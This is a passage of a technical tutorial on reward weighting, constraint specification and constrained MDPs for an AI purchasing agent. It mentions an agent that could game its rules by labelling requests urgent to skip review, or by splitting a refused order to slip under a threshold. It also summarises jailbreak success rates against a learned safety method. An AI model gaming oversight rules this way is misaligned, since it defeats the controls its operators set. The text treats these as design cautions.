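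These weights are meant to count people more if they give up more by joining the group. Measuring that sacrifice would require planning a separate trip for every traveller, so Zheng and colleagues use difficulty as a substitute. This rewards people for making demands, so travellers who learn how the system works have a reason to present every preference as a firm requirement. Benthall and Clark's check should reveal this kind of side effect.

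Zheng and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 6,000 requests with different rewards and tested it on 650 new tasks, three times each:

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.8 |

Training on the overall score made plans more useful on average but less fair, while DecompR improved both. The comparison doesn't show that the weights caused the difference, because DecompR also checks facts with tools and programs before it uses a model's judgment, and the researchers didn't train a version with the same checks and equal weights. All the tests were on travel planning.

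### How well models follow a rule for several users

Choosing a rule is of little use if the agent doesn't apply it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested whether 26 models could serve several simulated users under rules set in advance. Their general formula is a weighted sum of the users' values, with hard limits on which actions are allowed. In one scenario, users with different levels of authority give conflicting instructions, so the correct rule is a priority order. In another, the agent guards confidential data that only some users may see. In the third, it has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

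| Model | Choosing the right instructions | Keeping data private | Helping authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked data, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to see it. A test of privacy alone would have ranked it above the other two models. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test would have missed most of its leaks.

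The researchers ran further comparisons on four older models to test whether having several users caused the failures. When a single organiser spoke for all the participants, success in arranging meetings rose by 15 to 32 points, though part of that gain may come from one person having all the calendars. In the test of conflicting instructions, giving the models only one top-ranking user's request improved two of them, made one worse and left the fourth about the same.

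Writing the rule into the prompt didn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues added a list of verified identities and authority levels, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. One model's score rose by 7.3 points, another's fell by 5.8, and the other two showed no clear change. In a separate test, the prompt based authority on owning the task rather than on job titles, and often gave the most authority to a junior employee. Three models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower than when titles and authority matched.

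These users are simulated, and replacing the model that played them lowered the success rate for meetings by 3 to 28 points. The tests also measure how well a model follows a given rule, not how well it finds a fair one. Still, they are a good reason to implement the rule in ordinary code where possible. For the purchasing agent's floor, the harness can randomly select one request in three for direct approval, which is more dependable than telling a model to approve about a third. The selection should be tied to the original purchase so that employees can't withdraw a request that goes to a manager and resubmit it until it is approved directly.

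### Who sets the weights

A buyer who could set the weights would choose anything above 0.6, and finance would choose anything below it. The decision therefore belongs to someone responsible for both departments. The designer can show that person the outcomes instead of the weights. They can then choose among the pairs 10 and 2, 6 and 8, and 7.33 and 6 without doing any mathematics or arguing over whether the weight should be 0.3 or 0.5, which lead to the same outcome here.

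Yang and colleagues argue that authority in a deployed system should come from an explicit policy that others can audit, based on factors such as ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions. They warn that ranking people by seniority alone can reinforce existing power inequalities.

Some systems let users choose how to weight the objectives when they use the model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues' *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) treats each objective as a separate principal that offers the model incentives for certain words, up to a limit set by the user's weight for that objective. The model's output is the equilibrium of this game, and the user can change the weights without retraining the model. This suits a person balancing their own aims, but if there are other stakeholders, it lets the user decide how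 much their interests count.

Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium maximises the weighted sum of the objectives minus penalties for departing from the original model, and these penalties grow with the number of objectives. Splitting one objective into two identical ones, each with half the weight, would leave an ordinary weighted sum unchanged but would keep this system closer to the original model. So the designer would have to decide what counts as one stakeholder before anyone set the weights.

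### Fixed or context-dependent objectives

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that many failures of AI systems come from pursuing the wrong objective for the situation. They consider a single combined reward adequate when the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across situations and legitimate to trade against each other. Otherwise, the system must first work out which objectives apply, whose interests count, and which requirements no benefit can outweigh. For example, the usefulness of an answer doesn't make a privacy violation acceptable.

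Their case rests on argument, and it is persuasive about the need, since buying printer paper and building a new factory call for different treatment. The risk depends on who classifies the situation. Zheng and colleagues' results show that a judge's weights can drift when only the wording changes. An agent that classifies its own situation can shift the weights even more easily, by changing the classification. If urgent requests skip the manager, an agent rewarded for speed may learn to classify many requests as urgent, and employees will learn to label them that way.

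A designer can fix the rule in advance and still let it depend on context. In DecompR, for example, the weights differ between groups of travellers but not between plans for the same group. The facts that define the context, such as the amount of the order, should come from records the agent can't change, and the harness should read them before the agent proposes an action.

It is often clearer to keep the weights constant, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, and let a party's scores change with context. Suppose the buyer's weight is 0.7 and finance's score for an unreviewed purchase falls from 2 to −10 when the order exceeds €5,000. For ordinary orders, approving scores 7.6 and asking scores 6.6, so the agent approves. For large orders, approving scores 4 and asking still scores 6.6, so the agent asks. The agent is more careful with large orders because they matter more to finance, even though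 finance's weight is unchanged.

### Recording a renegotiation

Stakeholders may renegotiate the reward (Section 1). The designer should then give the new agreement a version number, as with the tool set in Section 3, and let each episode finish under the version it started with. Changing the weights during an episode can cause a reversal like the one in the work-and-play example.

| Field | Example |
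|---|---|
| Version | 2, replacing 1 |
| Change | Finance's average floor rises from 6 to 7 |
| Expected effect | Direct approvals fall from one third to one sixth, and the buyer's value from 7.33 to 6.67 |
| Agreed by | The heads of purchasing and finance |
| Reason | Too many unreviewed orders in the last quarter |
| Applies to | Requests opened from 1 October |

An agent whose episodes last for months can't always wait for them to end. The opposite extreme, keeping the original weights for ever, lets the first agreement overrule all later ones. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which blends the weights carried over from the past with the newly agreed ones:

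$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\, y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma} + (1-\eta)\, w_i^{\text{new}}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the party's current weight itself. At $\eta = 1$ the old agreement lasts forever, and at $\eta = 0$ only the new one counts. In a version of the work and play example where the person gradually comes to want only occasional play, the plan with $\eta = 0.9$ scored 3.105 out of a possible 3.200 by the original standard, and it still changed to suit the new preference after 15 days. With $\eta = 0$, the plan scored 2.635 by the same standard.

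The logs should record each party's score as well as the combined reward. At a buyer's weight of 0.6, approving and asking both score 6.8, so the combined reward can't show which of them served finance better. With separate scores, the company can recalculate last year's results under a proposed agreement before anyone signs it. But if the agent always had to ask under the old agreement, the logs contain no direct approvals against which to check finance's score of 2.

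## Specifying the constraints

A constraint limits what the agent may give up when it trades some of one benefit for more of another to increase its reward. Most constraints reach the designer in ordinary language. Before a program can apply one, someone has to decide what it covers, how the program will detect a violation and what should happen after one.

### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose the finance department tells the designer that the agent must not spend more than €1,000 without a manager's approval. For a large request, such as equipping a new office, one episode can include several orders. Let $c_t$ be the number of euros the agent spends without approval at step $t$, and let $d$ be 1,000. The designer can read the sentence in four ways:

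| The limit holds | Formula |
|---|---|
| On average over episodes | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t c_t\big] \le d$ |
| In every episode | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(\sum_t c_t \le d\big) = 1$ |
| At every step | $\mathbb{P}_\pi(c_t \le d) = 1$ for every $t$ |
| With a stated probability | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(\sum_t c_t \le d\big) \ge 1-\delta$ |

All four have counterparts among the seven formulations compared by Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With $\delta = 0.01$, the readings accept and reject different behaviour:

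| Unapproved spending | Average | Every episode | Every step | 99% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order of €900 in every episode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three orders of €400 in every episode | No | No | Yes | No |
| Two orders of €750 in half of the episodes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One order of €50,000 in one episode in 100 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One order of €200,000 in one episode in 100 | No | No | No | Yes |

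A policy that stays within the limit in every episode also satisfies the other three readings, but it usually earns less reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out. Requiring the limit to hold on average allows some behaviour that requiring it to hold with a stated probability rules out, and vice versa. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also stress that these two requirements aren't equivalent. They give robotics as a field where people often want the probability requirement, for example to limit the probability of a collision.

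An example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much episodes can vary under an average limit. Each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, until the agent goes right. If damage may not exceed 5 in any episode, the best policy goes left exactly five times. Under an average limit of 5, the policy in the paper goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average, but with the second, a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in 38 reaches 20 or more. The first policy also satisfies the average limit, so that limit allows this variation but doesn't require it.

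### Turning one kind of limit into another

Much of the available software handles only average limits. A designer can still use it to limit the probability of a violation, because the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations. An average limit of 0.01 violations per episode therefore ensures that at most 1% of episodes contain any. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) expresses the same condition as a share of safe steps. In episodes of $n$ steps, this share must average at least $1-\delta/n$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability that an episode contains a violation. For 20 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, the required share is 99.95%. If the designer required only 99% of steps to be safe, up to 20% of episodes could contain a violation.

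The conversion is stricter than necessary when violations cluster. If 0.5% of episodes contain three violations each, the expected number is 0.015, which exceeds the budget of 0.01. The designer can avoid this by recording in the state whether a violation has already happened and counting only the first one. Without discounting, the expected count then equals the probability of any violation.

A limit on every episode becomes a limit on every step if the state records how much of the budget is left. Wachi and colleagues define this remainder $\eta_t$ by

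$$\eta_0 = d, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, and require $c_t \le \eta_t$ at every step. At $\gamma_c = 1$ this is ordinary subtraction. After two unapproved orders of €400 the agent has €200 left, so the harness blocks a third. At $\gamma_c = 0.9$ the unspent budget grows by a ninth per step, and an agent that waited seven steps could spend about €2,090 at once. Finance would hardly accept that, so the designer should leave limits on money undiscounted.

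A limit that applies at every step can also define which actions are available. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (Hochuli, Miele and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that draws networks whose lines must not cross. Its safe actions in state $s$ are those whose next state breaks no rule. Allowing only safe actions turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. This works here because the program can calculate exactly what each action will do.

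The purchasing agent can't do the same for unauthorised payments. Every direct approval has a 5% chance of producing one, so no direct approval would be in the safe set. Limits that must always hold work well for facts the harness can check beforehand, such as whether a supplier's approval has expired. For uncertain outcomes, a limit on the average cost or on the probability still leaves the agent some actions it can take. When a request takes one decision and the cost is 0 or 1, as in Section 1, these two limits are the same.

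### Three classes and five fields

Besanson divides constraints into three classes: hard constraints, which the agent may never violate; soft constraints, which it may violate for a declared penalty; and escalation constraints, which describe when it must hand a decision to a person. In an MDP, a hard constraint removes actions, a soft constraint changes the value of actions, and an escalation constraint leaves asking a person as the only way to proceed.

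Each constraint has five fields: its source, its class, a predicate (a test that is either true or false for a given state, action and time), the point at which the system verifies it, and the response. Besanson's sample specification contains four constraints:

| Source | Class | Condition | Verified | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Escalation | An order of €50,000 or more | Before the call | Hold for up to 600 seconds, then deny |
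| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Hard | Supplier unverified or on a sanctions list | In the ordering tool | Block |
| Finance policy | Soft | Spending over 24 hours reaches €475,000 | After the order | Slow down later orders |
| Procurement contract | Escalation | Supplier new, or known for less than 90 days | Before the call | Hold for up to four hours, then deny |

When a constraint is checked determines how the system can respond to a violation. The finance policy caps spending at €500,000 over 24 hours, but the system checks spending after each order, so it can't stop the order that breaks the cap. If spending is at €474,000, an order of €49,000 goes through and takes it to €523,000. The system then delays later orders by between 1 and 148 seconds, depending on the excess. That may be enough for a soft constraint, but a company that meant €500,000 as an absolute limit would have to check it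 before each order.

The predicates in the sample are also easy to misread. The original test for suppliers is true when the order is allowed, while the test for large orders is true when the system must intervene. A program that intervened whenever either test was true would block valid suppliers and let invalid ones through. The designer should choose one convention and test each predicate on one case that requires intervention and one that doesn't.

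In this framework, a hard constraint needs a check that runs in the harness, in the tool or outside the agent's process. A rule that appears only in the prompt doesn't count as a hard constraint.

### Turning Article 14 into a rule

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. They must be able to override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system at all. Besanson interprets this for a purchasing agent as a duty to have a person decide on large orders, and writes the predicate as

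$$\varphi(s,a) = [\text{the call creates an order}] \wedge [\text{amount} \ge 50{,}000].$$

Suppose the agent proposes an order for €62,000. The harness checks the amount before making the call, holds the order and sends it to the procurement managers. What follows depends on their answer:

- if a manager approves within 600 seconds, the harness places the order;
- if a manager refuses, the agent makes a new plan;
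- if a manager changes the order, the harness checks the new version from the start;
- if nobody answers in time, the harness denies the order.

Neither €50,000 nor 600 seconds appears in Article 14. The company chooses both figures with legal advice, and Besanson acknowledges that scholars dispute how to turn the statute into such a rule. An agent that follows the rule perfectly has complied with the designer's reading of the law, which a regulator or court may reject. The company would also have to establish whether the article applies, since ordinary purchasing isn't among the high-risk categories that Besanson lists from the Act.

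The predicate limits each step separately. After a refusal, the agent could split the €62,000 order into two of €31,000, and neither would trigger the rule. A better predicate would add up all recent orders from the same supplier, so the state would have to record them.

### Whether a penalty could do the same job

Developers often put a constraint into the reward as a penalty. Besanson argues that no finite penalty can replace a hard constraint in general. The argument compares a safe action worth 0 with a risky one that earns $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise breaks the rule, for a penalty of $M$. The risky action is worth

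$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M.$$

Suppose an action earns 10 if it doesn't violate a constraint and incurs a penalty of 1,000 if it does. With a violation probability of 0.001, its expected reward is $9.99 - 1 = 8.99$, so the agent takes the risk. Raising the penalty doesn't prevent this, because for any penalty $M$, the action is still worthwhile if the violation probability is small enough.

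This argument fixes the penalty first and chooses the probability afterwards. A designer who knows the problem can work in the other order. Here the safe action is better whenever

$$M > \frac{(1-\varepsilon)G}{\varepsilon} = \frac{0.999 \times 10}{0.001} = 9{,}990.$$

The argument shows that no single penalty works for every gain and every probability. A penalty can still work in a known, finite problem, and other research finds that one often does. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a class of control problems, some finite penalty always enforces safety and larger ones don't harm the optimal solution, though the smallest such penalty is often impossible to compute.

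*SafeRL-Kit* (2022) gives a related theorem for penalties on the amount by which a policy exceeds its limits. Such a penalty leads to the same solutions as the constraints if it is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier, a weight per unit of cost that Section 9 explains. In the example, the two actions tie when the penalty is exactly 9,990, so in practice the penalty should be higher than the theorem's minimum.

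The designer still has to know which gains and probabilities to cover:

| Gain | Probability of a violation | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 9,990 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 99,990 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 999,000 |

A penalty of one million is large enough for all three rows until the company adds a tool with a smaller risk or lets the agent place bigger orders. Besanson notes that large penalties also make learning harder. With a penalty of 9,990 and a violation probability of 0.001, the result of a single run has a standard deviation of about 316. Estimating the action's value to within a standard error of 1 would take about 100,000 runs.

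If the designer records violations separately from the reward and sets their limit at zero, the size of the reward no longer affects whether a risky action is allowed. The agent must still discover the risk. If the action causes a violation in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 trial runs will show none, and the action would then look safe whether violations were recorded separately or penalized in the reward. When even one violation would be unacceptable, the designer needs a check that runs before the action and doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

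### Constraints that are hard to write down

Some rules have no obvious predicate. Suppose the agent must not reveal a supplier's confidential prices to a manager who isn't entitled to see them. A program can search the agent's messages for the exact price, but it would miss a sentence such as "this is about a tenth cheaper than our usual supplier".

One option is to learn the constraint from examples. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, start with texts labelled safe or unsafe and record the language model's internal activations as it reads them. From these numbers they compute a feature vector $f$ and learn a set of linear limits,

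$$w_k \cdot f \le \xi_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Together the limits enclose a region called a polytope, and the method treats a text as safe if its activations fall inside. The method checks the activations at each step as the model writes. If they lie outside the region, it moves them to a nearby point inside before the model produces the next token. The method uses no predefined categories of harm, but some of the limits came to specialise, for example in text about kidnapping or bullying.

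The tests used nine ways of tricking a model into harmful answers:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the method | With the method | Accuracy in classifying texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 91.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 84.0% |

Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. The training examples came from the three most effective kinds of attack on each model, so part of the improvement is against the kinds used in training. Chen and colleagues also report that Ministral-8B often wrote incoherent text under attack when the method was active, and incoherent answers may count as failed attacks. They offer no firm guarantee of safety, and the models are small and old.

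The experiments cover written answers. Tool calls raise the problem described in Section 5 again, because no boundary in the model's activations can show that a supplier's approval has expired unless the end date is in the model's input. A learned constraint is therefore more promising for governing what the agent writes to people than for deciding whether a payment is authorised, which the harness can look up.

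Besanson advises against having a second language model judge each action while the agent runs, because the extra model call adds delay and its verdicts can be inconsistent. A fixed classifier trained in advance avoids both problems, but it will still make mistakes.

### Errors in both directions

An imperfect predicate can block a valid action (a false positive) or let a violation through (a false negative). Suppose a classifier is right 91% of the time about both valid and invalid orders, and 5% of orders are invalid. Over 2,000 orders it would produce:

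| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 invalid orders | 91 | 9 |
| 1,900 valid orders | 171 | 1,729 |

About two thirds of the flagged orders are valid, even though the classifier sounds accurate, because it has many more valid orders than invalid ones to misclassify. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch some of the nine missed orders but also block more valid ones. Besanson asks the designer to declare this threshold for each constraint. The threshold should favour blocking for a hard constraint and reflect how serious the violation is for a soft one. For escalation, it also has to account for how many cases people can handle.

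One of Besanson's examples assigns a penalty of 1 to blocking a valid action and 100 to missing a violation. If both error rates are shares of all actions, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% lowers the expected penalty when the false negative rate falls by more than 0.04 percentage points, ignoring any penalty for extra escalations. If false positives are instead a share of valid actions and false negatives a share of invalid ones, and 5% of actions are invalid, the false negative rate has to fall by more than 0.76 points. Software usually reports errors the second way, so the designer should state what each rate is a share of before setting a threshold.

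### How long people take to answer

Sending the flagged orders to a person instead of blocking them rescues the valid ones, provided that somebody answers in time. Besanson models the reviewers as a queue. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and each of $c$ reviewers can complete $\mu$ cases per hour. The mean wait before a review begins is

$$W_q = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda},$$

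where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the probability that all the reviewers are busy when a case arrives. In the sample specification, two reviewers take six minutes per case on average, so together they can complete 20 cases an hour. The model then gives:

| Cases per hour | Mean wait | Mean wait plus review | No answer within 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 s | 429 s | 25% |
| 12 | 203 s | 563 s | 36% |
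| 16 | 640 s | 1,000 s | 57% |
| 18 | 1,535 s | 1,895 s | 75% |

Besanson compares the mean wait with the time limit, and by that test 12 cases an hour are manageable. But this test leaves out the time the review itself takes, and a mean doesn't show the slow cases. With the model's wide assumed spread of review times, 19% of reviews last more than 600 seconds, so those orders would fail even if every review started immediately. Fixing this requires a longer limit or quicker reviews rather than more staff. The last column overstates the problem at high loads, because in the model a case stays in the queue after its time has run out.

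False positives use the same capacity. If the agent handles 120 orders an hour, the classifier above sends nearly 16 of them to the reviewers, and the mean wait is almost ten minutes. Without the false positives, the reviewers would get five or six cases an hour and the mean wait would be about half a minute. Adding a third reviewer would also cut the mean wait at 16 cases an hour from 640 seconds to about 70.

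The queue model doesn't cover review quality. Reviewers who see too many cases may start approving everything, which would shorten the queue and make the figures look better. The company can watch for this by mixing in a few test orders that a careful reviewer would refuse.

Denying an order when the manager doesn't answer preserves the constraint but makes asking less valuable to the buyer. Asking is worth 6 if the manager always answers, but only 4.5 if a quarter of the questions time out and count as refusals.

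The time limit depends on when the system checks the constraint. Besanson ties it to the period in which the company can still undo the action, which is right for a review after the action, such as a manager's evening check of payments that go out overnight. An order on hold hasn't gone through yet, so there is nothing to undo. Its limit should depend on how long the purchase can wait, which for most office supplies is far longer than ten minutes.

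### The purchasing agent's constraints

The purchasing agent needs at least three constraints:

| Field | Supplier approval | Confidential prices | Unauthorised payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Company policy | Contracts with suppliers | Finance department |
| Class | Hard | Escalation | Soft |
| Predicate is true when | The approval has expired | A classifier's score for the message exceeds its threshold | A payment has no valid authorisation |
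| Verified | Just before payment | Before the message goes out | After payment, from the payment records |
| Response | Block the payment | Hold the message for the purchasing department, and don't send it if nobody answers | Count the payment against the budget |
| Limit holds | At every step | At every step | On average per request |

The last column fits its class only loosely. A soft constraint attaches a penalty to each violation, whereas finance has set a limit on the average number of violations. To declare the constraint in Besanson's form, the designer has to find the penalty that corresponds to that limit, which requires writing out the constrained problem in full.

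## Writing the constrained problem and testing each choice

Suppose the finance department limits unauthorised payments to an average of two per 100 requests, so the purchasing agent's budget is $d = 0.02$ unauthorised payments per request. The designer can then write the specification as a constrained MDP (CMDP) and solve it. Changing one part and solving again shows how much the solution depends on that part.

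### From the specification to a CMDP

| Part of the CMDP | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| States $S$ | One: a request is open |
| Starting distribution $\mu$ | Every episode starts in that state |
| Actions $A$ | Approve, ask a manager, decline |
| Transitions $T$ | Every action ends the episode |
| Reward $R$ | 10, 6 and 0 |
| Expected cost $c$ | 0.05, 0 and 0 unauthorised payments |
| Budget $d$ | 0.02 |

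The four components in Besanson's framework don't include the starting distribution or the transition probabilities, so the designer has to estimate these separately.

Besanson gives four conditions for reducing a specification to a CMDP (Section 1). First, the system must be able to evaluate each constraint in time. The designer can remove a forbidden payment from the action set only if the harness can recognise it beforehand. Otherwise the rule has to become a cost with a budget of zero, measured afterwards. Second, managers must answer within a known time, because otherwise asking them has no definite outcome. The third condition is measurability, which holds automatically when the states and actions are finite. Fourth, some policy must satisfy every constraint.

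A CMDP also requires an action's outcome to depend only on the current state and that action. If managers answer more slowly when the agent asks more often, the designer has to add the number of questions waiting for them to the state or limit how often the agent asks.

### A linear program over how often each action occurs

To solve a CMDP, the designer can work with the frequency of each action in each state instead of the policy itself:

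$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

These frequencies add up to 1 and are known as an occupancy measure. The expected return is $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)R(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, and the expected costs have the same form. The CMDP therefore becomes a linear program, in which the objective and all the limits are linear:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \\
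\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{\bar s,\bar a} T(\bar s,\bar a,s)\,x(\bar s,\bar a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) \quad \text{for every } s, \\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d_i \quad \text{for every } i.
\end{aligned}$$

The equation in the second line, where $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ run over all states and actions, requires the time spent in each state to match how often episodes start there plus how often the agent moves there. Once standard software has found $x$, the policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. In states the agent never reaches, the policy can choose any action.

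*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that for any policy, even one that uses the whole history, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same frequencies, so this method loses nothing. The post draws much of its theory from Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which has chapters on occupation measures and on the linear programming and Lagrangian approaches.

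For tasks that have to end, Section 6 recommended a discount factor of 1. Then $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ per episode, and the factors of $1-\gamma$ disappear. *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) shows that, under some technical conditions, an optimal solution of the undiscounted program still gives an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

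The purchasing agent makes one decision per request, so its frequencies are just shares of requests. With $x_A$ for approving, $x_M$ for asking a manager and $x_D$ for declining, the program is

$$\max\; 10x_A + 6x_M \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_A + x_M + x_D = 1, \quad 0.05x_A \le 0.02.$$

The budget allows the agent to approve at most 40% of requests. Asking is better than declining, so the agent asks about the other 60%, and the value is $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.6$ per request.

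This answer depends on the estimated risk of 5%. If the estimate comes from 50 unauthorised payments in 1,000 approvals, the true risk could plausibly be as high as 6.5%, and approving 40% would then produce 2.6 unauthorised payments per 100 requests. A cautious designer who used 6.5% in the program would approve 31% and accept a value of 7.23.

### The price of risk

The Lagrangian replaces each limit with a price. It subtracts $\lambda_i$ for each unit of cost $i$ above its budget and adds $\lambda_i$ for each unit below it:

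$$L(x,\lambda) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)R(s,a) - \sum_i \lambda_i\Big(\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)c_i(s,a) - (1-\gamma)d_i\Big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

At fixed prices, this is an ordinary MDP with reward $R - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$, plus a constant. For the purchasing agent, the best achievable value of the Lagrangian at price $\lambda$ is

$$g(\lambda) = \max(10 - 0.05\lambda,\; 6,\; 0) + 0.02\lambda.$$

No policy within the budget can be worth more than $g(\lambda)$, so the $\lambda$ that minimizes $g$ gives the tightest bound. When $\lambda < 80$, approving is best and $g = 10 - 0.03\lambda$, which falls as $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda \geq 80$, asking is at least as good and $g = 6 + 0.02\lambda$, which rises with $\lambda$. The minimum is therefore at $\lambda = 80$, where $g = 7.6$, the same value as in the linear program. The minimum of $g$ always equals the linear program's optimal value when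 the program is finite and has a solution.

The multiplier of 80 is also the value of allowing one more unauthorised payment. The agent could then approve 20 more requests instead of asking about them, which gains $20 \times 4 = 80$. If the company loses more than 80 from an unauthorised payment, the budget is too large.

### Why a fixed price can't produce the mixture

Section 8 left open which penalty corresponds to finance's limit. It is 80, but a penalty of 80 doesn't tell the agent what to do:

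| Price per unauthorised payment | Approving, after the price | Asking | Best policy | Unauthorised payments per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 6.05 | 6 | Always approve | 5 |
| 80 | 6.00 | 6 | Any mixture of the two | 0 to 5 |
| 81 | 5.95 | 6 | Always ask | 0 |

With the multiplier at 80, approving 40% of requests is as good as approving all of them, so an ordinary algorithm won't necessarily find the right mixture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes this as a fallacy in the common approach of finding the right multiplier and then solving the resulting MDP. An MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but in some CMDPs every deterministic policy is worse than a mixture.

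The reward hypothesis in the post's title is Rich Sutton's claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single reward. According to the post, this is too restrictive for problems with limits on other totals. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* similarly shows that no fixed reward over states and actions can express a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. Both results assume the original states, and adding information to the state can change the conclusion. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to specify exactly which goals a single reward can express.

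The same difficulty appears with more than one state. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing between the two options with equal probability meets both requirements exactly, but no fixed weighting of the three places ensures that an agent learns this policy.

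### Adjusting the price while the agent works

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier to the state and keep updating it after training. For the purchasing agent, the update after each request would be

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - 0.02)\big),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the request led to an unauthorised payment and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. Below 80 the agent approves, and the multiplier rises by $0.03\eta$ per request on average. Above 80 it asks, and the multiplier falls by $0.02\eta$. The rises and falls balance when the agent approves 40% of requests, so switching between two simple policies produces the right mixture.

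The updates must continue after training, because the policy at any one moment is usually either to approve everything or to ask about everything. If the multiplier starts at 0, the agent makes about $80/\eta$ more unauthorised payments than the budget allows before it first asks a manager, where $\eta$ is the step size. This is 80 extra payments with a step size of 1 and 8 with a step size of 10. Starting the multiplier at 80 avoids this.

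Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the average cost stays within the budget in the long run, and that the average reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the largest possible gap between a cost and its budget. In this example $B$ is 0.98, so the reward guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.48 per request with a step size of 1 and up to 4.8 with a step size of 10. The actual long-run loss is close to zero in both cases.

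*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests updating the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy settled at the required equal mix of the two actions. When the speeds were reversed, the policy kept swinging between the extremes. According to the post, nearly all research that uses two speeds has them in this reversed order. The post presents its method as promising but does not give a complete proof.

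### Whether a solution exists

If there are finitely many states and actions and the discount factor is below 1, the linear program has a solution whenever at least one policy satisfies all the limits. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends this result to countably many states and some infinite action sets, if the transition probabilities vary continuously and the rewards meet a condition weaker than continuity.

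If there is only one limit, the designer can check for a solution by ignoring the reward and finding the policy with the lowest cost. The problem has no solution if even that cost exceeds the limit. If there are several limits, the designer has to run the linear program with all of them at once, because there may be a policy that satisfies each limit but no single policy that satisfies them all.

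According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, forbidding randomness makes this check NP-hard, and so does giving many limits different discount factors. NP-hard means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Using one discount factor for all the costs avoids the second difficulty.

When the budget is zero, the best policy is to ask about every request, which is worth 6. This policy is also optimal for any multiplier of 80 or more, so a fixed penalty above 80 singles it out, as Section 8 found for known gains and probabilities. But the proof by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues doesn't apply, because it requires a policy that stays strictly below the budget, and no policy can make fewer than zero unauthorised payments.

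### Changing the state

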